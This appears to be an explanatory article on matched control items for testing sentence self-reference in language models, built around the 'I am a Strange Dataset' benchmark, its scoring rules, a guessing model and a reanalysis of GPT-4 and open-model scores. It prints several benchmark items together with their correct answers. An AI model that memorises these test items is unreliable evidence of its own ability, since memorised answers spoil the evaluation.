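# Matched controls for testing self-reference in language models

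## Self-reference, language about language, and what a control can show

Self-reference occurs when a sentence, an idea or a speaker refers to itself. For example, "This sentence has five words" describes itself, and a reader can check it by counting. Logicians have long worked with such constructions, humorists like them, and they are common in ordinary prose ("this chapter has three parts"). More recently, researchers have started presenting them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

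A model that wrongly judges "This sentence has five words" to be false may not have connected "this sentence" with the sentence in front of it, or it may have made the connection and then miscounted, as it would have with any other sentence. To tell a failure of self-reference from a failure of counting, researchers pair the sentence with a nearly identical one that doesn't refer to itself and compare the two answers.

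### Language about language

Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, call a statement metalinguistic when its subject matter is language rather than the outside world. One of their examples is "The expression 'kick the bucket' is an idiom meaning 'die'." This sentence mentions the phrase without using it, just as "'Paris' has five letters" is about a word, while "Paris is in France" is about a city. A metalinguistic statement can be about a whole language (how English forms its plurals) or a particular stretch of text (how many words a sentence contains).

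Sentence self-reference is narrower, and occurs when a sentence refers to itself, as in "This sentence has five words." Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, call this "metalinguistic self-reference". They exclude "I am Douglas Hofstadter", which is self-referential in a sense because it refers to its speaker, but makes no claim about language.

Model self-reference, by contrast, is a question or statement about the model that is answering, such as "Who wrote the last message, you or the user?" In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a question like this to 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's message, or as a system message, which usually holds standing instructions. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with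 a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven of the 25 models met the researchers' standard for recognising their own messages.

Sentence self-reference and model self-reference have little in common besides the name. A program with no representation of its own role in a conversation could verify "This sentence has five words", and a model could accurately identify which messages it wrote but be very bad at counting the words in them.

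### What a solver has to do

Take "The number of words in this sentence is nine." To judge it true or false, a solver has to:

1. Find the referent, meaning the thing that "this sentence" picks out. Here it is the very sentence the solver is reading.
2. Fix the referent's boundaries. It runs from "The" to "nine", and the last word belongs to it.
3. Count the words, which gives nine.
4. Compare that count with the number in the claim.
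5. Report the result in the form the tester wants, for instance "True".

Deciding where the sentence ends is harder than it looks. A solver who stops at "is" counts eight words and calls a true sentence false, because the word that states the count must also be counted. Counting is a separate difficulty, at least for language models, which take in text as chunks called tokens that may not match words or letters. Thrush and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for failures on their items, but did not test it.

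The list describes the task, but a solver may reach the answer another way. Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, describe a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees were trained to choose the item that matched a sample, and chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Further control conditions showed that the animals had learned 17 separate rules about which item to pick in which situation, rather than learning to match. Similarly, a language model that had seen "This sentence has five words" often enough in its training text could call it true without resolving a reference or counting anything.

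Only finding the referent and fixing its boundaries are special to self-reference. The other steps would be needed to count the words in any sentence. Developmental psychologists usually call such extra burdens "task demands". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the same abilities by more and less demanding methods. For grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct in the more demanding method, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability in the less demanding one. Models scored lower under the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A small model's failure on a complicated item is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

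Counting has already caused one dispute of this kind. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes letter puzzles (if abc becomes abd, what should pqrs become?) that she and Martha Lewis rewrote for made-up alphabets. People did about as well as on the originals, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses the objection that the rewritten puzzles also require counting, so a poor score may not reflect poor analogical reasoning.

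Counting may be the ability under study in a test of metalinguistic skill, but in a test of self-reference it is a prerequisite skill, one the solver needs before self-reference can affect the score.

### Control items and matched pairs

A control item removes the feature under study from a test item but keeps its other demands. The two items form a matched pair. Thrush and colleagues, whose dataset made this pairing explicit, match the word-count sentence with a control that places the claim "The number of words in the following sentence is nine" above the original sentence. The solver must still find the referent, count, compare and report, but the referent is now separate from the claim and is given in full.

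The control difference is the control score minus the self-referential score. A positive value means that the self-referential version was harder. Other paired evaluations use the same reasoning. *CogBias* (2026), a test of biased judgement in language models, asks a model each question with and without a trigger, such as an irrelevant number, so a change in the answer suggests that the trigger caused it. It also matters that both versions go to the same model. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with Pavlov's dogs. Two dogs may salivate at different rates to begin with, so the better experiment plays two tones to each dog and pairs only one tone with food.

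Controls can expose both false successes and false failures, and *Running cognitive evaluations on large language models* (Ivanova, 2023) describes a case of each. In early 2023 a study credited a GPT-3.5 model with theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else believes. The study used only stories in which a character held a false belief, for example about the contents of a popcorn bag labeled "chocolate". When stories with true beliefs were added, for example because the bag was transparent, the model's score fell from 90% to 35%. In the other case, GPT-2 failed to make verbs agree with distant subjects, and researchers concluded that its grammar had a gap. But the human participants had received instructions and 40 practice trials, while the model had received only the test sentences. Another model, Chinchilla, did better than the humans when it was given some example sentences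 first.

Matched controls for self-reference mostly guard against the mistake in the GPT-2 case, where a tester concludes that an ability is missing when the failure has another cause. Li and colleagues edited the internal representations that mark a message as the model's own in six models, and the models almost entirely stopped identifying their messages as their own. The edit might simply have damaged the models' ability to read, so the researchers also asked for the last number in the message and for the product of two unrelated numbers, neither of which depends on who wrote the text. The models still answered at least 93% of these questions correctly.

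All this depends on the control closely matching the original item. The "following sentence" control is about twice as long as the original and has two sentences instead of one. Any extra difference like these that could explain a gap in scores is a confound.

### Why the abilities are nested

No test can isolate sentence self-reference from other skills, such as counting or spelling, for logical rather than practical reasons. A sentence that refers to itself makes a claim about a piece of language, so it is already a metalinguistic statement, and judging it takes whatever skill the claim calls for. Schneider and Anastasopoulos accordingly include understanding "This sentence is short" in their list of open questions about models' metalinguistic abilities.

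A tester can make the prerequisite easier by changing the predicate, but some prerequisite always remains. Judging "This sentence has a verb" requires less than counting words does. Judging "This sentence is in red ink" requires hardly any linguistic knowledge, but the solver needs to see colour.

A tester also cannot assume the prerequisite from a model's fluency. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* that "having the structure is not the same as talking about the structure". For example, a model may write faultless nine-word sentences and be unable to say that they have nine words.

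The nesting runs one way only. A model can have the metalinguistic skill and lack the self-reference, counting the words of any sentence a user quotes and losing its way when the sentence is about itself. The reverse combination, judging self-referential claims by actually working them out while lacking the skills they require, is not possible. (Model self-reference sits outside this argument. "Who wrote the last message?" needs no word counts, though it has prerequisites of its own, such as reading the conversation.)

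### Reading a pair

A model can pass or fail each member of a matched pair, which makes four outcomes.

| Control item | Self-referential item | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model has the prerequisite skills and handles the self-reference, unless luck or a shortcut did the work. |
| Pass | Fail | The prerequisite skills are there, so self-reference is the likely trouble, provided there is no confound. |
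| Fail | Fail | The prerequisite skills are probably missing. Whether the model could handle the self-reference remains unknown. |
| Fail | Pass | Given the nesting, this looks like a lucky guess, a memorised answer, or a control with some difficulty of its own. |

Failure on both the self-referential item and its matched control is the result most easily misread as a problem with self-reference. It isn't evidence either way, because a model that can't count words will miss the self-referential item whether or not it understood what "this sentence" meant.

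A single pair is also poor evidence, because many of these items offer only two answers. A model that guesses independently on both members of a pair will produce each of the four possible outcomes a quarter of the time, including the one that looks like a specific failure of self-reference. A tester therefore has to look at scores over many pairs and allow for guessing.

### A simple guessing model

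Suppose every item has two possible answers, so that the chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 50%. Let m be the share of items whose prerequisite skills the model has. On those it gets the control right. On the remaining 1 − m it guesses, and half the guesses come out right:

control score = m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5 + 0.5m

The self-referential version demands more. Let r be the share of those same m items on which the model also handles the self-reference. It then knows the answer on a share mr of all the items and guesses on the rest:

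self-referential score = mr + 0.5(1 − mr) = 0.5 + 0.5mr

The control difference is what remains after subtraction, 0.5m(1 − r).

*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the practice of subtracting wrong answers from right ones on true-false exams back to 1920. With two-choice items, this subtraction gives m directly, so 90% right and 10% wrong gives an m of 80%.

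Suppose a model scores 90% on the controls and 70% on the self-referential items. From the control score, 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 0.8. From the self-referential score, 0.7 = 0.5 + 0.5mr, so mr = 0.4 and r = 0.5. The model has the prerequisites for four items in five and handles the self-reference on half of those. The 20-point control difference clearly points to self-reference.

Suppose a model scores 55% on the controls, so m = 0.1. Even if it fails at self-reference completely, with r = 0, its self-referential score only drops to 50%, so the largest control difference it can show is 5 points. This is a floor effect, in which scores are so near chance that a real difference between the conditions can barely show. Scores of 55% and 53% therefore don't establish that self-reference has little effect on the model. They give r = 0.6, but a self-referential score of 51% would have given r =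 0.2. On a test of 100 items, those estimates are only two answers apart, which is one reason sample size matters so much for paired tests.

The control difference can't exceed the control score minus 50 points, so the same difference can mean different things. If a model scores 90% on the control items and 70% on the self-referential ones, the difference is 20 points and r is 0.5. If it scores 70% and 50%, the difference is still 20 points, but m is 0.4 and r is zero, so the model doesn't handle self-reference on any item it is equipped to attempt. Comparing the control differences alone would make these two models look equally good at self-reference.

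### What the model assumes

The formulas assume that on each item the solver either has every skill the item requires or has nothing useful and guesses blindly. Kanzow and colleagues report that critics have objected to this since the 1920 formula appeared, because examinees often use partial knowledge to guess. The formulas also assume that the wording contains no clues that give the answer away.

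The formulas for m and r also assume that strength in one skill cannot make up for the lack of another. *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) uses the educational measurement term "non-compensatory" for models that assume this. The standard non-compensatory model is called DINA. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) explains that DINA requires a student to master all of an item's skills, then adds a "guess" rate for lucky answers and a "slip" rate for unexpected errors. The formulas for m and r amount to a DINA model with the guess rate fixed at one half and the slip rate at zero.

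Assuming zero slips is optimistic, but it doesn't change the estimate of r if the slip rate is the same for both versions. Suppose the model slips on 10% of the items it has the skills for. A control score of 90% then means m = 1 rather than 0.8, because slips account for the entire missing 10%. The estimate of r is still the self-referential score's margin over chance divided by the control score's margin, 20 points over 40, because the slip rate cancels out.

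Of the formula's assumptions, blind guessing is the most likely to fail on self-referential items. A solver that takes the unfinished beginning of the sentence as the referent counts eight words and is wrong every time, because Thrush and colleagues wrote each false ending to be true of the beginning alone. If the earlier model with m = 0.8 and r = 0.5 makes this mistake whenever it mishandles the self-reference, it gets 40% of the items right by working them out and another 10% by guessing where it lacks the prerequisites. Its total score is 50%, so the formula would return r = 0, even though the model handles half of the items for which it has the prerequisites. Self-referential scores well below 50% would suggest an error like this, since guessing alone doesn't produce them.

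Both members of a pair must also make the same prerequisite demands, or m means something different in each formula. Interpreting the four outcomes as well as the averages also requires the guesses within a pair to be independent. A model that answers "True" to everything violates this independence. Because the two members of a pair share a correct answer, the model passes both or fails both, and on a balanced test it scores 50% on each version, like a blind guesser.

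The outcome counts partly test these assumptions. For the model with scores of 90% and 70%, the formulas and independent guessing together predict that it passes both members on 65% of pairs, passes only the control on 25%, passes only the self-referential item on 5%, and fails both on 5%. The last two figures should be equal whatever m and r are, because both come only from guesses on items whose prerequisites the model lacks. A surplus of pairs where the model fails both suggests that it has a habit such as always answering "True". If it passes only the self-referential item much more often than it fails both, the control probably has some difficulty that the original lacks.

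## I am a Strange Dataset: the items and the scores

Thrush and colleagues released *I am a Strange Dataset* in January 2024. They knew of no earlier challenge that tested AI systems on metalinguistic self-reference. Douglas Hofstadter's writings on self-describing language inspired the dataset, and its title adapts that of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*. Some items have matched controls of the kind described above.

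### One beginning, two endings

Each item consists of an unfinished statement about itself and two possible endings with the same number of words. One ending makes the statement true if "this sentence" means the finished sentence, and false if it means only the unfinished beginning. The other ending does the reverse.

The beginning "The penultimate word in this sentence is" has seven words, and the second to last is "sentence". A solver who looks only at those seven words will add "sentence", but this makes "is" the penultimate word, so the completed statement is false. The correct ending is "is", which gives "The penultimate word in this sentence is is". This looks like a typing error, but it is true.

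The item works only if the wrong ending is tempting. If the choice were between "is" and "banana", a solver could reject "banana" without working out where the sentence ends, because it is wrong on either reading. The endings are also equal in length, which gives the finished sentence the same number of words either way and keeps one ending from being more probable merely because it is shorter.

Some items are about grammar or code rather than counting or position. In one, "This sentence" can end with "has a verb" or "lacks a verb". The beginning has no verb, but either ending supplies one, so only "has a verb" makes the sentence true. Another item is a short Python function that contains the text "theoretically, this function" and then calls itself on its last line, passing either "recurses infinitely" or "stops eventually". The function would stop without that line, but the call makes it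 repeat forever, whichever words it passes.

Four people with experience in computer science, linguistics or cognitive science wrote 208 items, following instructions to be as creative as they could within the schema. The evaluation set contains 200 of these. Three others serve as worked examples in prompts, and five as an entry test for human participants. One of the writers also wrote ten items that another expert could not understand without an explanation. These form a separate collection called "I am an Impossible Dataset". One reads "Now, I list a digit thirteens: pi. Letter count the words. Conceded? Errorless." The numbers of letters in its words, in order, are the first thirteen digits of pi.

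### What the items require

After the items were written, one of the experts devised ten tags for the kinds of knowledge they require. The largest groups are negation and scope, meaning words such as "not" and "all" (94 items), numerical operations (62) and the location of an element in the sentence (55). The smallest group, items that involve a question, has 22. An item can have several tags, with an average of about two, so one hard item can lower the scores of several groups.

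One item involving a hypothetical begins "If you added a word here: _ this sentence would be". The false ending is "eleven words", which is the count for the ten words of the beginning plus the imagined word. The solver also has to include the two words of the ending, which bring the finished sentence to twelve words and the total with the imagined word to thirteen.

The sub-word group covers letters, syllables and other parts of words. One item begins "Evary werd en thas sentance iz mispelled" and is true when it ends with "except the words at the end." The multi-channel group mixes languages or media. In one item, "The penultimate word of this sentence is in the" can end with "Español language" or "Inglés language". Only the first ending makes the sentence true, because "Inglés" is a Spanish word.

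### Four ways to score an answer

Three of the four scores are calculated from the model's loss on a piece of text, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. L(x | y) is the loss on text x when it follows text y.

The generation score uses no instructions at all. The model receives the beginning, and the tester compares the losses on the two endings:

generation score = 1 if L(true ending | beginning) < L(false ending | beginning), otherwise 0

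Thrush and colleagues regard this as the main ability under test. But the score also depends on things unrelated to truth. For example, a model might give "is is" a low probability just because writers rarely repeat the word.

For the validation score, the model reads a finished statement with a request to judge it true or false. The tester compares the losses on the words "True" and "False", and does this separately for the two versions of each item:

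validation score = ½A + ½B

A is 1 if L("True" | true statement) < L("False" | true statement), and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if L("False" | false statement) < L("True" | false statement), and 0 otherwise. A model thus earns half credit when it judges only one version correctly. Since one version is true and the other false, this happens only when it gives both the same verdict, as a model that always answers "True" does.

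The relative score removes that kind of bias. Let R be the loss on "True" divided by the loss on "False" for a given statement, so that a low R means the model leans towards "True":

relative score = 1 if R(true statement) < R(false statement), otherwise 0

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 90% after the true version and 80% after the false one, and gives "False" the remaining probability in each case. It labels both statements true, so it gets half credit on validation. Its R is about 0.05 for the true version and 0.14 for the false one, so it gets full credit on the relative score. The model distinguishes the two statements, but its threshold for answering "True" is too low.

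The relative score also works better for ambiguous items. One item reads "Why doesn't this question have an answer? It does, though." It is labeled true in the dataset, but GPT-4 judged it false, which is defensible because the question presupposes something untrue. The alternative ending is "It just doesn't", and it is easier to agree that this version is worse than to decide whether the first is true.

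The chain-of-thought score uses the model's written reasoning instead of losses. A program searches the text for "true" and "false". An answer to the true version counts as correct only if it contains "true" but not "false", and the reverse holds for the false version. Each correct answer is worth half a point, as in validation. An answer that contains neither word, or both, earns nothing, so a model can score far below 50% because of format alone.

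### The human check

To test whether ordinary readers can solve the items, the researchers showed each of the 400 finished statements to up to ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They put the two versions of each item in different batches. The workers had no special training in these puzzles, but all had good records on the site and had passed the five-statement entry test. They were allowed to look things up online but not to use AI.

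As a group, the workers scored 89.25% on validation and 93.00% on the relative score. The researchers used the shares of workers who answered "True" and "False" in place of a model's losses, so a statement counted as correctly judged when most of its workers were right. A majority can be much more accurate than its members. If ten workers each had a 75% chance of being right, independently of one another, a majority would be right on about 92% of statements. The human scores are therefore good evidence that the items have answers people can agree on, but they probably overstate how well a typical individual would do. A single model's scores are not raised by pooling answers in this way.

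### Scores from January 2024

The researchers tested 14 models. Eleven had downloadable weights, including several versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The other three were Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which they queried on January 7, 2024. In the table, "zero-shot" means the prompt contained only instructions, and "few-shot" means it also contained solved examples. Chance is 50% throughout.

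| Measure | Other models, lowest to highest | GPT-4 | Human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 52.50–57.00% | not measured | not measured |
| Validation, zero-shot | 50.00–58.50% | 59.25% | not measured |
| Validation, few-shot | 49.50–55.25% | 60.25% | 89.25% |
| Relative, zero-shot | 48.50–60.00% | 64.50% | not measured |
| Relative, few-shot | 50.00–61.00% | 66.00% | 93.00% |
| Chain of thought | 0.00–52.75% | 66.00% | not measured |

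GPT-4, the best-performing model of the time, was the only one to score significantly above chance on every measure the researchers applied to it. It has no score for generation, the ability they cared about most, because OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens. That was enough to compare "True" with "False" but not to compare whole endings.

For some models, the margin of error is more informative than the average about how the model answered. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 50.00% on few-shot validation, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.75 points. Guessing blindly on each statement would give an interval of about ±5 points. An interval as narrow as ±0.75 arises only if nearly every pair earned exactly half credit, which means that the model hardly responded to the statements and gave both versions the same verdict in all but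 about two of the 200 pairs.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 59.25% on zero-shot validation is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Its interval of 4.25 points is consistent with a model that gave both versions the same verdict in about 59% of pairs, judged both correctly in about 30% and got both wrong in about 11%. Blind guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. GPT-4's relative scores were higher, at 64.50% and 66.00%, so its probabilities often shifted in the right direction between the two versions, but not enough to change its answer.

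Many of the low chain-of-thought scores have little to do with self-reference, because many of the open models did not produce a usable "true" or "false" for every statement. One 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.00%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without chat training scored 2.50%. Only seven of GPT-4's responses lacked a usable answer.

Larger models did somewhat better. Thrush and colleagues averaged the loss-based scores of the open models at each of four sizes, and the average rose with each increase in size. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, so this would happen by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4%. That is weak support for a trend, and three of the four averages come from only two models each.

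### Which items were hardest

Averaged over all models and all loss-based measures, scores were highest for items with a question (62.55%) and items about whether something is present in the sentence (61.01%). They were lowest for location (47.72%), hypotheticals (48.61%), sub-word items (51.52%) and numerical operations (51.75%).

Two of these averages fall below 50%, as they would if models sometimes took the unfinished beginning as the referent. Some individual results also fit this error, such as the relative score of only 25.00% that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without chat training got on the hypothetical items. But there are 630 such scores across the ten tags, and about sixteen of them would be significantly below chance by luck alone. The averages are also within three points of 50%.

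GPT-4 contributed only four of the 63 scores behind each average, and its weaknesses differed from those the averages show. On location items it scored between 56.48% and 64.81% on the loss-based measures, and 71.30% when it wrote out its reasoning. On numerical items it scored between 53.23% and 55.65% with every method. Location items were thus mostly a problem for the weaker models, while GPT-4 also did poorly at arithmetic on the sentence's own contents. It did best on items about grammar, with 84.00% on one of the relative scores, though that group has only 25 items.

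### Right verdicts from wrong counts

One item reads, "The numerical digit symbol '1' appears in this sentence exactly 1 plus one times." The statement is true because the symbol appears twice, once in quotation marks and once after "exactly".

GPT-4 judged the statement true, but its written reasoning was that the symbol "1" appears once and the word "one" appears once. It missed one of the two symbols and read "1 plus one" as a list of things to find instead of a sum. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the verdict was correct. Thrush and colleagues say that GPT-4 arguably should not have received credit, but the chain-of-thought score checks only the verdict.

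Two errors rarely cancel like this, but a solver who miscounts will more often still judge a false statement correctly. "The number of words in this sentence is eight" is false, and a solver who wrongly counts seven or ten words will also call it false. Only a miscount of eight leads to the wrong verdict. The same solver will usually reject the true version as well, since seven and ten don't match "nine" either. The pair then earns half credit, so the average stays at chance. But a correct "False" on a counting item is very weak evidence that the solver counted correctly. Asking for the count would be more informative, since a guess is much less likely to hit the right number than the right one of two verdicts.

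### No published scores for newer models

Nobody appears to have published results on the dataset for models released in 2025 or 2026. Papers from 2026 still rely on the original scores. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* repeats the findings that models perform at or near chance and that GPT-4 is well below humans. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of statements whose truth values depend on each other in a circle, cites the dataset to support the claim that metalinguistic self-reference is difficult for language models. Both papers make these claims in the present tense, but the evidence dates from January 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

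Testing more models would not take much work, because Thrush and colleagues published their code with a script for doing so. They also encrypted the items to keep them out of training data collected from the web. The encryption doesn't protect the examples printed in the paper, so a new run should report scores on those examples separately.

The scoring would need more attention. Testers can't get the probabilities that the loss-based scores require from many commercial models, so only the chain-of-thought score is left. That score gives no credit to a response containing both "true" and "false", even if its conclusion is right. A newer model whose responses discuss both possibilities before reaching a conclusion could get every item right and still score close to zero, unless the tester scores only the final answer.

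## The dataset's controls and what they could separate

Where possible, Thrush and colleagues reworded items to describe a different sentence, then retested the models to find out how much of the dataset's difficulty came from self-reference.

### From "this sentence" to "the following sentence"

To make a control, the researchers replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and put the original statement underneath, unchanged. One original begins "The food words that this sentence contains are guava and cake" and can end with "and also carrot", which makes it true, or "but not carrot", which makes it false because the ending itself contains the word "carrot". In the control for the false version, the first sentence claims that the following sentence mentions guava and cake but not carrot, and the false original appears below it.

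The solver no longer has to realise that the claim's own last words count. The correct answer stays the same, because the claim and the sentence below it attribute the same property to the same sentence.

Some items cannot take this form, including two of the worked examples in the original prompts. One opens with "I am the text you are reading", and the other is "here in reversed is order word the", which is true because its own words are in reverse order. The researchers reworded 97 items, used two as worked examples in the new prompts, and compared the other 95 with their originals. The controls cover slightly less than half of the 200 items in the evaluation set. The rest probably include more of the items that refer to themselves in unusual ways, so a difference between the 95 items and their controls may not hold for the whole dataset.

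### An item with doubled words

One item doubles every word except the last two. It begins "Out out of of all all the the words words" and ends "them them are repeated". Without the doubling, it would read "Out of all the words in this sentence literally all of them are repeated." The statement is false because "are" and "repeated" appear only once each. A solver who checks only the first 24 of its 26 words will call it true.

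GPT-4 called it true, explaining that "every word in the sentence is indeed repeated". It seems to have treated the last two words as a comment on the sentence rather than part of it, a mistake that self-reference invites. If so, the control should have helped, because it puts "are repeated" plainly inside the sentence to be checked. The control is a 28-word claim about the following sentence, also written in doubled words, followed by the original 26 words. GPT-4 gave the same response to it, word for word.

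GPT-4 failed both versions, which suggests that it overlooked two single words at the end of a long run of doubled ones. But its response refers only to "the sentence", so it is unclear which of the two GPT-4 checked. It may have judged the lower sentence as a statement about itself, in which case it did the original task twice. A correct answer would have been just as hard to interpret, because the right answer is "false" whichever sentence the solver checks, and whether or not it connects the two.

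### The differences

The table gives the control differences (control score minus self-referential score) in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Other models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | not measured | −9.47 to 0.00 |
| Validation, zero-shot | +12.11 ± 6.84 | −4.74 to +5.26 |
| Validation, few-shot | +3.68 ± 6.84 | −3.68 to +4.74 |
| Relative, zero-shot | +10.53 ± 10.53 | −2.11 to +8.42 |
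| Relative, few-shot | +6.32 ± 10.53 | −6.32 to +6.32 |
| Chain of thought | +1.05 ± 7.37 | −25.79 to +30.53 |

Each of the 95 pairs accounts for about one percentage point. In zero-shot validation, GPT-4 judged 23 more of the 190 statements correctly in the control form. With chain-of-thought prompting, the difference was two statements.

Excluding chain-of-thought results, the researchers calculated 63 differences across all the models. Two of these are further from zero than their margin of error, while chance alone would produce about three. One of the two, −4.74 ± 3.68 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, is in the opposite direction from what a problem with self-reference would produce and is probably due to chance. GPT-4's +12.11 is harder to attribute to chance. It is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 comparisons.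 The probability of at least one such gap among 63 differences is around 3%.

GPT-4's zero-shot relative difference is nearly as large, but its interval reaches zero. The interval's width is consistent with GPT-4 passing only the control in about 19 pairs and only the self-referential item in about 9, so the difference comes from a modest imbalance between these counts. The next-largest difference on this measure is +8.42, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without chat training. That model scored 48.50% on the full set of originals, so it showed no skill that self-reference could have disrupted, and noise evidently produces differences of this size.

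All five of GPT-4's differences are positive, which Thrush and colleagues take as a sign that self-reference made the items harder for it. Five independent measures would all be positive by chance 1 time in 32. But these five use the same 95 items, and the validation and relative scores come from the same probabilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

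### Chain of thought

The largest differences in the table are the least informative. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without chat training scored 30.53 points higher on the controls than on the self-referential items when it wrote out its reasoning, while the 70-billion-parameter chat version scored 25.79 points lower. Taken literally, these results would mean that self-reference severely hindered the smaller model and greatly helped the larger one.

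The smaller model scored only 5.25% on the full set of originals. Adding 30.53 points would put it at about 36% on the controls, still well below the 50% it could have got by always answering "True". Since a response without a usable verdict scores zero, a model's score can move by tens of points when it produces usable verdicts more or less often, even if it judges the statements equally well. The prompts for the controls also contained different worked examples, so a model may have copied the answer format from one set but not the other. Thrush and colleagues give little weight to these score differences for similar reasons, noting that the open models are below chance on both versions and extremely sensitive to prompting.

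One Mistral model scored zero on both versions, so its difference of 0.00 ± 0.00 is not strong evidence that they are equally hard.

GPT-4 nearly always gave a verdict on the original items, so its chain-of-thought difference of +1.05 points deserves more attention. Perhaps GPT-4 could work out what "this sentence" meant when it wrote out the steps. But the interval runs from about −6 to +8 points, so the result is consistent with either moderate difficulty with self-reference or none.

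### What the guessing formulas imply for GPT-4

The published table gives each difference but not the two scores it was calculated from. GPT-4's scores on all 200 originals can be used in place of its scores on the 95, with some loss of accuracy. The formulas for blind guessing then give rough values for m, the share of items for which GPT-4 has the prerequisite skills, and r, the share of those items on which it also handles the self-reference.

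| Measure | Original | Implied control score | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, zero-shot | 59.25% | 71.36% | 43% | 43% |
| Validation, few-shot | 60.25% | 63.93% | 28% | 74% |
| Relative, zero-shot | 64.50% | 75.03% | 50% | 58% |
| Relative, few-shot | 66.00% | 72.32% | 45% | 72% |
| Chain of thought | 66.00% | 67.05% | 34% | 94% |

The estimates of r range from 43% to 94%, all for one model on one set of items. Prompting might change how well GPT-4 handles self-reference, but most of the spread could also be noise. Accounting only for uncertainty in the control difference, r is 33% to 64% for zero-shot validation, about 49% to 100% for few-shot validation, and about 66% to 100% for chain of thought. Uncertainty in the original scores would widen all three ranges. Only the zero-shot validation result is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 handling the self-reference on every item it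 could otherwise solve.

GPT-4's validation difference fell from 12.11 to 3.68 points when the prompt included worked examples, but the scores don't support the conclusion that the examples taught it to deal with self-reference. On the full set of originals, the examples raised GPT-4's validation score by only one point, so most of the narrowing must have come from a lower score on the controls, unless the examples had a quite different effect on the 95 originals than on the rest. The fall of about 8 points is also within the margin of error for a comparison of two such differences.

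Another weakness of zero-shot validation is that it depends on the model's threshold for answering "True". If the control prompt moved GPT-4's threshold closer to the right place, GPT-4's control score would rise even if it got no better at telling true statements from false ones. The relative score removes this bias, and GPT-4's difference on it is still 10.53 points. A threshold shift is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the relative difference is too uncertain to rule that out.

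The stand-in scores are only approximate. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 23.50% with chain of thought on all 200 originals. Its score fell by 25.79 points on the controls, so it must have scored at least 25.79% on the 95 originals paired with them. The 95 pairs are evidently not exactly representative of the full dataset.

### Weaker models had no room to show a difference

For most of the other models, the controls could not have revealed a problem with self-reference because of the floor effect. A model that scores 53% on the controls can show a difference of at most 3 points. Most of the validation intervals are wider than that, and the relative ones extend about 10 points either way.

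The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model has a few-shot validation difference of +0.53 ± 0.79, one of the narrowest intervals in the results, but this precision is misleading. The model gave both items in nearly every original pair the same verdict, and it evidently did much the same with the controls. The two scores therefore agree because the model hardly responded to either version.

The near-chance scores on the controls do support Thrush and colleagues' more limited conclusion that self-reference can't be the only thing that makes the dataset hard, since models also fail when the claim is about another sentence. GPT-4 was the only model that didn't score near chance, and even it was not especially good at the controls. Thrush and colleagues report "some limited evidence" that GPT-4 has extra difficulty with self-reference. They expect that difficulty to remain as models improve at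 the other skills, but add that "we do not have overwhelming evidence".

The expectation makes sense because the control difference is 0.5m(1 − r). A model that mishandles half of the self-referential items would show a difference of only 2.5 points at m = 0.1 but 22.5 points at m = 0.9. A problem that was invisible in the open models of 2023 could therefore become obvious in a model that counts and spells reliably. It could also disappear if whatever improves m also improves r. The 2024 results can't distinguish these possibilities, because only GPT-4 had an m large enough for the difference to be noticeable.

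Later work has not always been this cautious. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* explains that the controls test whether models can handle metalinguistic language in general, but it summarizes the result as models struggling with metalinguistic self-reference. For 13 of the 14 models, the control results don't justify singling out self-reference. Schneider and Anastasopoulos stay closer to the evidence by citing the dataset under a question that is still open.

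The controls also can't show which prerequisite skill is missing. An original and its control require the same counting, handling of negation and conversion of text into tokens, so m combines all three. Thrush and colleagues mention both tokens and the scarcity of such statements in training text as possible causes, and the controls can't separate the two.

### Completing a claim about an unread sentence

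Ten of the eleven generation differences are negative, which seems to suggest that self-reference helps, and the other is zero. The average is −3.7 points. None of the differences is outside its own margin of error, and the eleven results are not independent because all the models completed the same items. Still, the direction is consistent enough to need an explanation.

The order of the text may be the reason. A language model's loss on a word depends only on the words before it, and in these controls the claim comes before the sentence it describes. If the testers gave the model "The number of words in the following sentence is" and compared the losses on "nine" and "eight", the model would have to complete a claim about a sentence it had not yet read. If they instead compared the losses on the last word of the lower sentence, the model could copy "nine" or "eight" from the end of the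 claim it had just read, whether or not the claim was true. Neither comparison would reveal much about the model's metalinguistic skill.

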